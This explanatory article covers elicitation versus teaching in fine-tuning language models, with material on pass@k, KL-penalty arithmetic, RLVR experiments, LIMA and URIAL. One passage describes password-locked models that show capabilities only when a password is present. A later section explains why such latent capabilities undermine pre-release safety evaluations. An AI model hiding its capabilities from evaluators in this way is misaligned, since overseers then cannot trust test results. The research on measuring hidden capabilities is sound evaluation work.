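# How much fine-tuning is needed to elicit a behaviour already present in a pretrained model

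## Base models, fine-tuning and what "already present" means

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which developers train a neural network to predict the next word in a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Base models can often do things that they rarely do when someone simply types in a question. A modest amount of further training, called fine-tuning, can make such a rare behaviour the usual one, and researchers have tried to measure how little is enough.

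Fine-tuning may bring out an ability that the base model already had, which researchers call elicitation, or it may supply one that the model lacked, which they call teaching. The two are hard to tell apart, mostly because "already had" can mean several things.

### How a base model assigns probabilities

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. After "The capital of Germany is", to take the example in *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026), it should put the highest probability on "Berlin", a much smaller one on "Bonn" and a smaller one still on "Paris". Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text:

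P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

To generate a response, a computer draws one token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats.

Any particular long response is very improbable, even a typical one. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of less than one in a billion. The probability of a behaviour, such as answering a question correctly, is the sum of the probabilities of all the responses that count as that behaviour. The standard design gives no token a probability of exactly zero, so every behaviour that text can express has some positive probability under every prompt. Saying that a base model "could" produce a correct proof is therefore true but uninformative, because it could also produce any given page of gibberish. It is more useful to ask how probable the behaviour is and what it takes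 to make it more probable.

A base model can produce the right fact without presenting it as an answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, went on to mention the governor of Florida, and then produced scraps of what looks like web-page clutter. Tülu 3 405B, which was further trained as an assistant, also named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

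### What prompts, SFT and RLVR change

A model predicts each token from the text before it, so a prompt changes the probabilities of everything that follows without changing the model's weights (the numbers set in pretraining). For example, if a few solved problems come before a new one, the likely continuation is a solution.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects pairs of a prompt x and a response y, then adjusts the model's weights to increase the sum of log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) over all the tokens of all the example responses. This makes each token in an example a little more probable given the prompt and the tokens before it. Because the developer supplies the responses, they can be ones the model would almost never have generated.

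Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name introduced by *Tulu 3* (2024), trains on the model's own attempts instead. The model generates answers to a question and a program checks each one, for instance by comparing the final number with the known solution or by running the code against tests. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the reward as 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and training maximizes the expected reward. This generally makes the tokens of correct attempts more likely and those of incorrect attempts less likely. Unlike SFT, RLVR depends on the model already producing the behaviour at some rate, because there is no success to reinforce if no attempt is ever correct.

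Either kind of training can update all of a model's weights or only a few. The most common way to train fewer parameters is LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). It freezes each weight matrix W and trains an addition BA, where B and A are thin matrices whose product has low rank. For a 12,288 by 12,288 matrix, which has about 151 million entries, a rank-one addition has 24,576 trainable numbers. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, LoRA cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and matched or beat full fine-tuning in quality.

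### Three senses of "already present"

Researchers who call a behaviour already present in a base model may mean any of these:

- The behaviour appears at some measurable rate when they sample from the model.
- Some prompt produces it reliably.
- Very little training makes it reliable.

A behaviour can pass one of these tests and fail another. *The Elicitation Game* trained language models to show certain capabilities only when the prompt contained a password. Someone who samples from such a model without the password might conclude that the capability is missing. Fine-tuning brought the capability out without the password, and worked better than the other methods the paper tested.

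An influential early definition does not separate the senses of "already present". Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, counted a model as capable of a task if it could be made to do the task by prompting, by fine-tuning on much less data than pretraining used, or by any other technique that harnesses latent capabilities "rather than adding new capabilities". The last clause assumes the distinction between latent and new capabilities that the definition should explain. The condition on data is also loose, since nearly all fine-tuning uses much less data than pretraining.

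Even a strict limit on training would not guarantee that the behaviour was already present, because a model can learn an invented fact from a handful of repetitions. Needing little training is good evidence of elicitation when the behaviour is complicated and the examples could not have fully specified it, but weak evidence when the examples contain everything there is to learn.

Codex, built by Chen and colleagues, is probably a case of teaching, at least in large part. They fine-tuned GPT models on 159 gigabytes of Python code, for 100 billion tokens. On HumanEval, their set of 164 programming problems, a GPT model with 12 billion parameters solved none with a single attempt per problem, while Codex at the same size solved 28.8%. They were surprised to find that starting from a pretrained model sped up training but did not improve the final result. If the code alone was enough, there is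 little reason to credit what the base model had already learned.

Lambert describes the opposite picture, in which training after pretraining mostly amplifies valuable behaviours that the base model already has. The Allen Institute for AI raised the average benchmark score of its small OLMoE Instruct model from 35 to 48 by revising only that later training. But Lambert expects this account to hold only for lighter training, not for frontier models on which developers spend far more compute after pretraining. It seems right to draw the distinction case by case and to treat many cases as a mixture.

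### Why equal starting scores do not settle it

If a base model scores zero on a test and the fine-tuned model scores well, the training did not necessarily add the ability. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains that a test score reflects only demonstrated behaviour, so a latent capability (one the model has but does not show under ordinary prompts) can look exactly like an absent one.

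They note that "4", "A simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct responses to the question "What is 2 + 2?". If a test accepts only the bare number, a model that can add but tends to comment on the question scores zero, and so does a model that cannot add. Repeating the test would not distinguish them. A few examples with bare numbers as answers would, because the model that can add only needs to learn which kind of response to give, while the other needs to learn arithmetic.

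The difference therefore shows in how the models respond to training. Donoway and colleagues report that first teaching a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication written in a different notation, cut the information it then needed for the target task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Because the researchers taught the model the skill themselves, this is better evidence than a comparison between two models that might differ in many ways.

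### Capability and tendency

A capability is something a model can do under some conditions, and one genuine success is enough to establish it. A tendency is how often the model shows a behaviour under given conditions, so estimating it takes many samples across the relevant prompts.

Chen and colleagues measured a gap between the code Codex could write and the code it did write. They gave it a new programming task preceded by three solved problems. Codex wrote worse code when the solutions contained subtle bugs than when they were correct. This difference was greater in larger models, even though they were more able to write good code. Adding an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. Chen and colleagues thought the models' unfamiliarity with buggy prompts was unlikely to explain much of the difference, because the public code in the training data is full of such bugs.

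Tendencies do not follow from capabilities across different models either. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) tested models for risk aversion, introversion, a preference between red and blue, and ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions on matters outside one's knowledge). Models with similar capability profiles differed in these tendencies, and the differences predicted how well they did on tasks. This matters for fine-tuning because a small amount of training can change a model's tendencies a great deal without changing its capabilities.

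### Counting attempts: pass@k

The usual way to find out whether a model can do something, as opposed to whether it usually does, is to let it try repeatedly. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Chen and colleagues give three HumanEval problems that Codex solved with probabilities 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per sample. The formula gives:

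| Chance per sample | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Average of the three | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

The same Codex model solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

In practice p is unknown, and putting the observed success rate into the formula gives an estimate that is too low on average. Chen and colleagues instead draw n samples, count the c correct ones and compute 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If one of 200 samples is correct, a random 100 of them have a 50% chance of including it, so the estimate of pass@100 is 0.5. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that no estimator can be unbiased with fewer than k samples.

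Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, point out that a rise in accuracy from 30% to 60% could mean that the model now solves new problems, or that it more consistently solves ones it could already solve occasionally. They call these capability expansion and efficiency improvement. A score at k = 1 mixes the two, and larger values of k help to separate them. The paper defines expansion by what the model can solve with unlimited attempts, but with unlimited attempts a model could solve everything, because even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. The test therefore needs a realistic limit on k, and choosing that limit is partly a judgment about what counts as present. In mathematics, a high k also gives the model more chances to reach the right number by bad reasoning. The sampling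 settings matter too. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best setting for a hundred attempts was much more random than the best setting for one.

### What "how much" can mean

Performance gap recovered puts a small intervention on a common scale:

performance gap recovered = (score after the small intervention − starting score) / (score after full training − starting score)

If a model starts at 20%, reaches 50% after a little training and 80% after full training, the small intervention recovered half of the gap. The term "gap recovered" comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), which trained strong models on the answers of weaker ones and used the weak model's score as the starting point. The ratio doesn't show how large the gap is, since going from 78% to 79% also counts as recovering half if full training reaches 80%. Full training may also have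 taught the model something new, in which case the gap isn't all latent capability.

The size of the intervention can be measured in training examples, training steps, trained parameters, bits or samples, and none of these converts reliably into another.

Fine-tuning is easiest to measure by counting examples, but one example may be a single label or several pages of worked solution. In RLVR, an example is a question with a checkable answer, which the model may attempt many times. Zhai and colleagues gave SFT and RLVR the same 200 problems, which required searching a small set of documents. SFT used one expert demonstration per problem, while RLVR made ten passes with eight attempts per problem, or 16,000 attempts in all. They then tested the models on 100 questions whose second search depended on the result of the first. The starting model could solve 77 of them within 64 attempts, the RLVR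 model 81 and the SFT model 73. The differences are only a few questions, but RLVR raised the number solved and SFT lowered it, with the same number of examples.

Steps count updates to the weights, and a thousand steps can all use the same example. Parameters count how many weights may change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap between the pretrained and the fully fine-tuned model, and that training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Even a run that trains very few parameters can use any amount of data. Excess description length, measured in bits, estimates how much generalizable information a model absorbs from its examples. Sampling involves no training, but it has to be repeated for every new question.

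### Judging a model before release

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, developers' safety policies commonly set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that would pose severe risk and call for new precautions. To apply these thresholds, a developer has to estimate the most a model can do, not just what it does when asked. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* calls tests used for this purpose "maximal capability evaluations".

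Anyone who wants a dangerous capability that a model lacks has to supply the missing knowledge, but Donoway and colleagues warn that people with little data and compute may be able to bring out a latent one. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have sometimes discovered latent capabilities long after a model's release. A low score before release is therefore reassuring only to the extent that the testers tried at least as hard as later users will. Outside testers often cannot try that hard. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that they often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time.

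## Raising a response whose starting probability is known

Suppose a model gives a certain response to a prompt once in a thousand samples, so the starting probability p is 0.001. The model can already produce the whole response, so prompting or training only has to make it common. The target can also be a class of responses, such as every correct answer to a question. The arithmetic is simplest in odds, p / (1 − p). A probability of 0.001 means odds of 1 to 999, and 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1.

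### Examples in a prompt

In-context learning is the effect that solved examples in a prompt have on a model's output. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) start from the fact that the sentences of a document usually share a subject and a format, which the paper calls a latent concept. A model that predicts text well has to infer this concept from the text so far. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 gave "Polish" the highest probability as the next word after "Marie Curie was". On this account, the examples were evidence that the text was a list of people and their nationalities, and taught GPT-3 nothing about Curie.

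Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of example 1 × likelihood ratio of example 2 × …

The likelihood ratio of an example is its probability under the target concept divided by its probability under the alternatives. For simplicity, suppose the model always gives the target response under the target concept and never gives it otherwise, so the prior probability of the concept is also 0.001. If each example is ten times as probable under the target concept, each one multiplies the odds by ten. Starting from odds of 1/999, one example raises the probability to about 0.01, two to 0.09, three to 0.50 and four to 0.91, so someone who tried only one might conclude that examples don't work.

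Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, predictions become optimal as the number of examples grows. One condition is that each example must provide more information about the concept than is lost by joining unrelated sentences in ways that are rare in ordinary text, such as putting "Mahatma Gandhi" straight after "German". They also trained small language models on artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. In-context learning failed when the examples came from concepts absent from pretraining, as expected if prompts only select among concepts the model already has. But reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10–40%, whereas a product of likelihood ratios is the same in any order.

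It is less clear that large models work this way. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) fitted a Bayesian formula to the behaviour of seven Gemma and Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Its average error was 0.163, compared with 0.160 to 0.168 for three non-Bayesian formulas. The Bayesian formula also needed a fitted coefficient for how much each example counts, so a fixed ratio such as 10 is unlikely to hold in practice. Arora and colleagues conclude that their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but do not prove it.

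### Demonstrations that change the weights

In SFT, the effect of an example depends on the developer's settings as well as on the example itself. Suppose a model has one adjustable parameter, the log odds z of the target response, which has probability p. The slope of log p with respect to z is 1 − p, so a training step with learning rate η adds η(1 − p) to the log odds. At p = 0.001, this multiplies the odds by about e^η. A learning rate of 2.3 would reproduce the factor of 10 from the prompting example, and a lower rate would give a smaller factor for the same demonstration. The developer can also keep raising the odds by training on one demonstration repeatedly, although under Bayes' rule seeing the same evidence again would not change them.

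A real model has no separate weight for each response, so making one more likely also changes the probabilities of others. Arora and colleagues saw this when they fine-tuned small models on one of the five kinds of artificial text from pretraining. The fitted prior for that kind of text rose abruptly once the training data passed a certain size, rather than by a steady factor per example, and this threshold was higher for larger models. Enough SFT also made the models worse at predicting the other four kinds, so it did more than select among the five. Direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected response, fitted the Bayesian picture even less well. It lowered the models' scores even on the preferred kind of text.

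In *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, Fan (2026) derives prompting, SFT and reinforcement learning from a single Bayesian template. The equivalence holds between ideal probability distributions, and Fan does not claim that practical algorithms reach them. It seems best to use the odds calculation to estimate how large a change is needed, and to find by experiment how many training steps produce it.

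### The cost of selection in bits

In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They maximize

E[r(y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the starting model, π is the trained model, r(y) is the reward for response y and β sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over responses from the trained model, and it measures how far training has moved it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible model under this objective is

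π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is Bayes' rule again, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Korbak and colleagues point out that without the penalty, the best strategy is to produce only the highest-scoring responses, even if there is just one of them.

If a correct response earns 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, the formula multiplies the odds of success by exactly e^(1/β). Going from 0.001 to 0.9 means multiplying the odds by 9 × 999 = 8,991, which takes a β of about 0.11. The correct responses keep their proportions among themselves, and so do the incorrect ones, so the divergence depends only on the two totals:

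0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.001) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.999) ≈ 8.5 bits

No model that succeeds 90% of the time on this prompt can have a smaller divergence from the starting model.

Many different models would succeed every time. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that as β approaches zero, the penalty selects the one closest to the starting model. Sampling from that model is equivalent to sampling from the starting model and discarding the failures. At p = 0.001, its KL divergence from the starting model is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. The paper adds that a network usually cannot represent this model exactly, and that lowering β then pushes the network towards a handful of correct responses.

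This measure puts elicitation and teaching on the same scale. If a model treats all ten-digit numbers as equally likely, making it give one particular number, such as an invented phone number, 90% of the time takes about 29 bits. Making it give a long proof that it already writes once in a thousand attempts just as reliably takes less than a third as many bits. The proof contains far more information than the phone number, but nearly all of that information comes from the model.

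The cost in bits grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. Finding a success by sampling takes 1/p attempts on average, which quickly becomes impractical. The table gives the cost of reaching a probability of 0.9 from various starting points:

| Starting probability | Factor on the odds | Divergence | Prompt examples needed, at a ratio of 10 | Chance that 64 samples all fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81 | 2.5 bits | 2 | 0.1% |
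| 0.01 | 891 | 5.5 bits | 3 | 53% |
| 0.001 | 8,991 | 8.5 bits | 4 | 94% |
| 0.000001 | about 9 million | 17.5 bits | 7 | 99.99% |

### When every sample fails

A common method for RLVR is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which draws several answers to each question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If every answer fails, all the differences are zero and the reward gives no training signal. When each answer has a probability p = 0.001 of succeeding, every answer fails in about 94% of groups of 64.

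Smaller groups are less likely to contain both correct and incorrect answers. *ThinkPrior* (2026) calculates that a group of eight contains both 99.2% of the time at p = 0.5, but only 33.7% at p = 0.05 and 0.8% at p = 0.001. When correct answers are rare within a group, GRPO gives them a large weight. One correct answer among 64 gets a weight of √63, or about 7.9, while each failure gets about −0.13. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the average signal still shrinks at least in proportion to p, because groups with a correct answer are so rare.

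Demonstrations avoid this problem, but someone has to have them already. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) analyses simple reinforcement learning with one correct response and a reward of 1 or 0. If the model samples the correct response, which happens with probability p, the gradient is that of the response's log probability, the same as in SFT on that response. Otherwise the gradient is zero. At p = 0.001, a sampled attempt therefore provides, on average, a thousandth of the gradient that a demonstration does.

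A better algorithm cannot remove the need for sampling, at least in the simplified setting studied by Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* They consider the largest factor by which the best model under the penalized objective raises any response's probability. In the running example, this factor is 0.9 / 0.001 = 900. They prove that any algorithm in their framework needs at least that many samples, up to a constant factor. A good algorithm can need far fewer graded responses, so the bound concerns computation more than feedback.

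Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked out what GRPO with a KL penalty would do under ideal conditions. If q is the success probability after the previous round, the next round sets the odds to the starting odds multiplied by

exp(1 / (β√(q(1 − q))))

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. Any stable end point lies above the starting probability, unless the model starts at exactly 0 or 1. Mroueh then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, on grade-school mathematics problems with β = 0.1. Its average success rate on 1,319 test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%.

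That is far less than the ideal formula implies. Since √(q(1 − q)) is never more than one half, the factor at β = 0.1 is at least e²⁰, or about 485 million, enough to raise a question's success probability from 0.001 to almost 1. The formula gives the end point of ideal training, but real training takes small steps from a limited number of samples, and the test questions were new to the model. The formula is therefore a poor guide to how far a particular run will get. *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR* (2025) proves that performance collapses above a certain step size, so larger steps are not a simple remedy.

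Questions in Mroueh's study that had no successes in 50 samples before training hardly improved. Their starting probability could still have been above zero, since a model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would fail 50 times in a row about 8% of the time. But a low enough probability has the same practical effect as zero. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no correct sample and a model's relative performance across training checkpoints. This is weaker evidence, because a worse model would fail on more problems anyway. Hints and easier practice problems can help produce the missing successes.

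### Changing the starting probability on purpose

*The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that further training depends on how much probability the pretrained model already gives to good responses. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested this by setting the starting probability themselves. Their first target was the box-of-chocolates line from the film *Forrest Gump*, without punctuation. They made two copies of each of four Qwen models. They fine-tuned one copy on a mixture of 20% the line and 80% other film quotes to make the line more likely, and trained the other to make it less likely.

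They then applied reinforcement learning to both copies and to the unmodified model. A response containing the exact line earned up to 1, with a deduction for extra text, and any other response earned 0. The table gives the share of 10,000 samples that contained the line before and after this training:

| Model | Raised copy | Unmodified model | Lowered copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
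| Qwen2-7B | 28.8% → 99.6% | 3.5% → 99.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0% → 0% |

Every raised copy learned to produce the line, and every model that started with no successes still had none at the end. Between these extremes, unmodified Qwen2-7B made no progress for about 40 steps and then rose to nearly 100% success. The odds for unmodified Qwen3-1.7B rose by a factor of 23 in Clay and colleagues' figures, although they describe it as having failed entirely. This looks more like slow learning than a strict threshold.

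Comparing copies of the same model is the strongest part of the design, because it holds size and pretraining fixed. The remaining confound is that fine-tuning on the other film quotes may also have helped the raised copies. A copy fine-tuned only on those quotes would have separated the two effects.

Qwen3-8B never produced the line under the training prompt, so its starting rate was zero. But it probably saw such a famous quotation many times in pretraining, and might well have produced it if asked for it. When RLVR fails in this way, the failure is therefore poor evidence that a behaviour is absent.

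Clay and colleagues also tried giving partial credit, based on how many single-character edits separated a response from the film line. This brought unmodified Qwen3-1.7B to 48.8% and Qwen2-1.5B to 7.0%, but both had already succeeded about once in 200 or 300 samples. Unmodified Qwen3-8B and all the lowered copies, which had never succeeded, stayed at zero. The film line results therefore do not support the researchers' conclusion that a sufficiently detailed and accurate reward can teach behaviours with vanishingly small starting probabilities.

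Their second target was the answer to one problem from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. It asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The solutions lie on two lines, with 67 pairs on one and 51 on the other, and both lines include (0, 0), so the answer is 117. The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already had assistant training and so was not a base model. Clay and colleagues measured its success rate with 128 samples:

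| | Raised copy | Unmodified model | Lowered copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.6% | 3.9% | 0% |
| After, with reward only for the right answer | 85.9% | 10.2% | 0% |
| After, with partial credit | 86.7% | 92.2% | 0% |

With so few samples, the unmodified model's rise from 3.9% to 10.2% is a change from 5 correct answers to 13. Clay and colleagues attribute its slow progress to how rarely it sampled a correct solution. But Qwen2-7B started with a slightly lower chance of producing the film line, 3.5%, and went on to produce it almost every time. The starting probability clearly matters but does not determine the result by itself. A mathematical solution is longer than a film quote and can take many forms, which may make it harder to reinforce.

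The partial credit came from a 32-billion-parameter model, which checked each attempt for five steps that the researchers had specified for this problem. Later steps earned more. A reward like this conveys part of the solution, so the jump to 92.2% is not a clean case of elicitation. The unmodified model did combine the steps into valid solutions that differed from the one used to train the raised copy, which suggests that it was doing more than copying a fixed text. With one film line and one problem, though, the experiment cannot show whether such gains carry over to other tasks. (Separate runs with random rewards used larger sets of prompts.)

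The lowered copy never gave the right answer, but with partial credit its average reward rose to about 0.6. A response earns that score by completing all five steps, or by answering 118, which counts (0, 0) twice. The copy may have recovered most of the solution without producing the number that the earlier training had suppressed.

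## Instruction following from a thousand examples or a short prompt

Following instructions is a much broader behaviour than giving the film line, a single fixed response, because the model has to answer whatever someone asks, in a suitable form, and then stop. Base models often repeat the question, make up further questions or add background instead of answering, as Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*.

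Instruction following is too broad for anyone to calculate its starting probability, so researchers have asked how few examples turn a base model into a usable assistant. The best-known experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used models far behind today's best. The experiments still matter because they produced the main hypothesis about what this kind of training does, and the main evidence against it.

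### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

In this literature, alignment means training a model to respond as a helpful and harmless assistant. In 2023 it often involved datasets with millions of instructions, followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMa 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. They named the resulting model LIMA, for "Less Is More for Alignment".

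The researchers wanted the thousand examples to have varied prompts, with responses that all read like those of a helpful assistant. They took 400 questions and answers from the Stack Exchange forums, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow, 150 pieces of fiction from a Reddit writing forum and 50 examples from an existing collection of language tasks. They wrote the remaining 200 themselves, including 13 that fully or partly declined a harmful request. From Stack Exchange they kept only highly rated answers, and dropped any that were very short, very long or in the first person. Though small in number, the examples came to about 750,000 tokens of text, and the final model had gone through them between five and ten times.

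The experiment tested Zhou and colleagues' "superficial alignment hypothesis". The hypothesis is that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches the model which of its already learned formats to use when interacting with people. If that is true, a fairly small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

On 300 new prompts, crowd workers compared LIMA's responses with those of other assistants. They preferred LIMA's response or saw no clear difference in 43% of cases against OpenAI's GPT-4, 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an older OpenAI model trained with RLHF. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a copy of LLaMa 65B fine-tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. This comparison is the most informative because both models started from the same base.

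Zhou and colleagues also graded responses themselves, including 20 to prompts unlike anything in the training data, such as a request for a stand-up routine about a Californian power company. They rated nine of the 20 excellent, seven acceptable and four failures. The training examples had no information about the power company, so what LIMA wrote about it must have come from pretraining.

Conversation gives a similar result. Each of the 1,000 training examples had a single exchange, and LIMA failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten test conversations. After the researchers added 30 example dialogues and trained again from the base model, it failed on 1 of 46. Thirty dialogues are too few to teach conversation from scratch, so they seem to have elicited an ability the pretrained model already had.

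The preference scores are good evidence that LIMA had learned to respond like an assistant, but weak evidence about its accuracy, because a reader can judge whether advice sounds helpful but may not notice a mistake in a calculation. The score of 43% against GPT-4 also includes ties, so people preferred GPT-4 more than half the time.

To test the effect of quantity, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller LLaMa model on increasing numbers of Stack Exchange examples and asked ChatGPT to rate the responses for helpfulness from 1 to 6. A 16-fold increase in data did not raise the ratings, whereas filtering the examples for quality raised them by half a point. The same limit applies here, so the model may have stopped improving, or it may have improved in ways that ChatGPT's ratings did not measure.

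### Comparing base and aligned models token by token

Lin and colleagues looked for more direct evidence of what alignment changes. They had an aligned model answer a question, always choosing its most probable token. At each position they gave the base model the same question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token that the aligned model had chosen. (This method also works for models trained with reinforcement learning.)

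Across 1,000 examples, the aligned model's token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. In three pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters each, Lin and colleagues put the share of tokens outside the top three at 5–7%, slightly below the 7.8% implied by those averages. These tokens were mostly stylistic or cautious words, such as "Thank", "However", "Here" and "cannot". In one answer, the base model's first choices already included "Chihuahua" and most of the details about the breed's size. The base and aligned models differed most in the first few tokens and agreed more later in the answer.

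This fits the Bayesian picture of prompting. Once an answer begins like an assistant's, the base model tends to continue it that way. Lin and colleagues report that starting the answer with "Thank you for asking! The" was enough for a base model to give the right answer.

However, the percentages make the two models look more alike than they are. The base model always sees the aligned model's text so far, so it never has to plan the answer or continue from its own mistakes. A single token can also decide whether an answer is right. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an aligned model correctly added $204, $160 and $330 to get $694, but the base model's first choice for the first digit of the total was 8 instead of 6. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues,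 2024) makes a comparison with chess, where a weak program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but finding and correcting the other 5% could be very complicated.

### A prompt in place of training

If alignment mostly changes style, a prompt might have the same effect. Lin and colleagues wrote a 1,011-token prompt called URIAL, which contains general instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, followed by three sample questions and answers. The answers acknowledge the question, give details (often in a numbered list) and end with a short summary. One answer, to a question about torturing a friend who stole money, explains the ethical problem and suggests something constructive.

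GPT-4 scored responses from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored them for safety. The average scores were:

| Base model | Simple prompt, no examples | URIAL | Developer's aligned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Prompting Llama-2-7B with plain-answer examples and no general instructions raised its score only to 3.18, so most of URIAL's gain came from its style and instructions. Lin and colleagues thought that coding, mathematics and tasks that require a model to act over many steps might still need training.

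The result held up less well on other models and another test. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, used MT-Bench, in which a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and each answer is scored out of 10. Llama-3-70B with URIAL scored 7.71 on first questions and 5.09 on follow-ups, compared with 8.96 and 8.51 for the version Meta trained as an assistant. GPT-4's base model showed a similar pattern. Only two of the base models with URIAL beat the developer's assistant version on first questions. These were Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had used.

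Part of the gap came from the prompt. URIAL's examples have no follow-up questions, and adding some raised Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44, though Meta's assistant version scored 7.73. Adding more examples to the prompt stopped helping after 10 to 30. Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting with fine-tuning on the same examples, using between 3 and 4,000. With high-quality examples, the two were almost equal on first questions, but fine-tuning was clearly better on follow-ups. Failing to elicit a behaviour with a prompt is therefore poor evidence that the base model lacks it.

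Zhao and colleagues also found that URIAL's examples contributed less than had been thought. Lin and colleagues had always taken the most probable token and penalized repetition. With the same settings and no examples, the base model Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first questions, against 7.00 with URIAL. For this model, the sampling settings alone were enough to elicit most of the ability to answer.

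### Answers without questions, and training on one task

Each LIMA example pairs an instruction with a response. Hewitt and colleagues wanted to know whether a model has to learn the connection between the two, so they fine-tuned base models on the responses and left the instructions blank. This can teach a model what good responses look like in general, but not which response goes with which instruction.

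A language model then compared the answers with those of a model fine-tuned on the full instruction-response pairs, with win rates adjusted for length. A win rate of 50% would mean equal quality. Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of the time after fine-tuning on responses alone, and 2.4% without fine-tuning.

The base model could apparently already match responses to instructions. Given an instruction, Llama-2-7B assigned a higher probability to the right response than to the response to another, randomly chosen instruction 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% after ordinary LIMA training and 50% by chance. Some of the failures probably reflect length, since longer texts have lower probabilities regardless of content. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the base model gave even higher probability to text that was not a good response to any instruction, and that training on responses corrected this.

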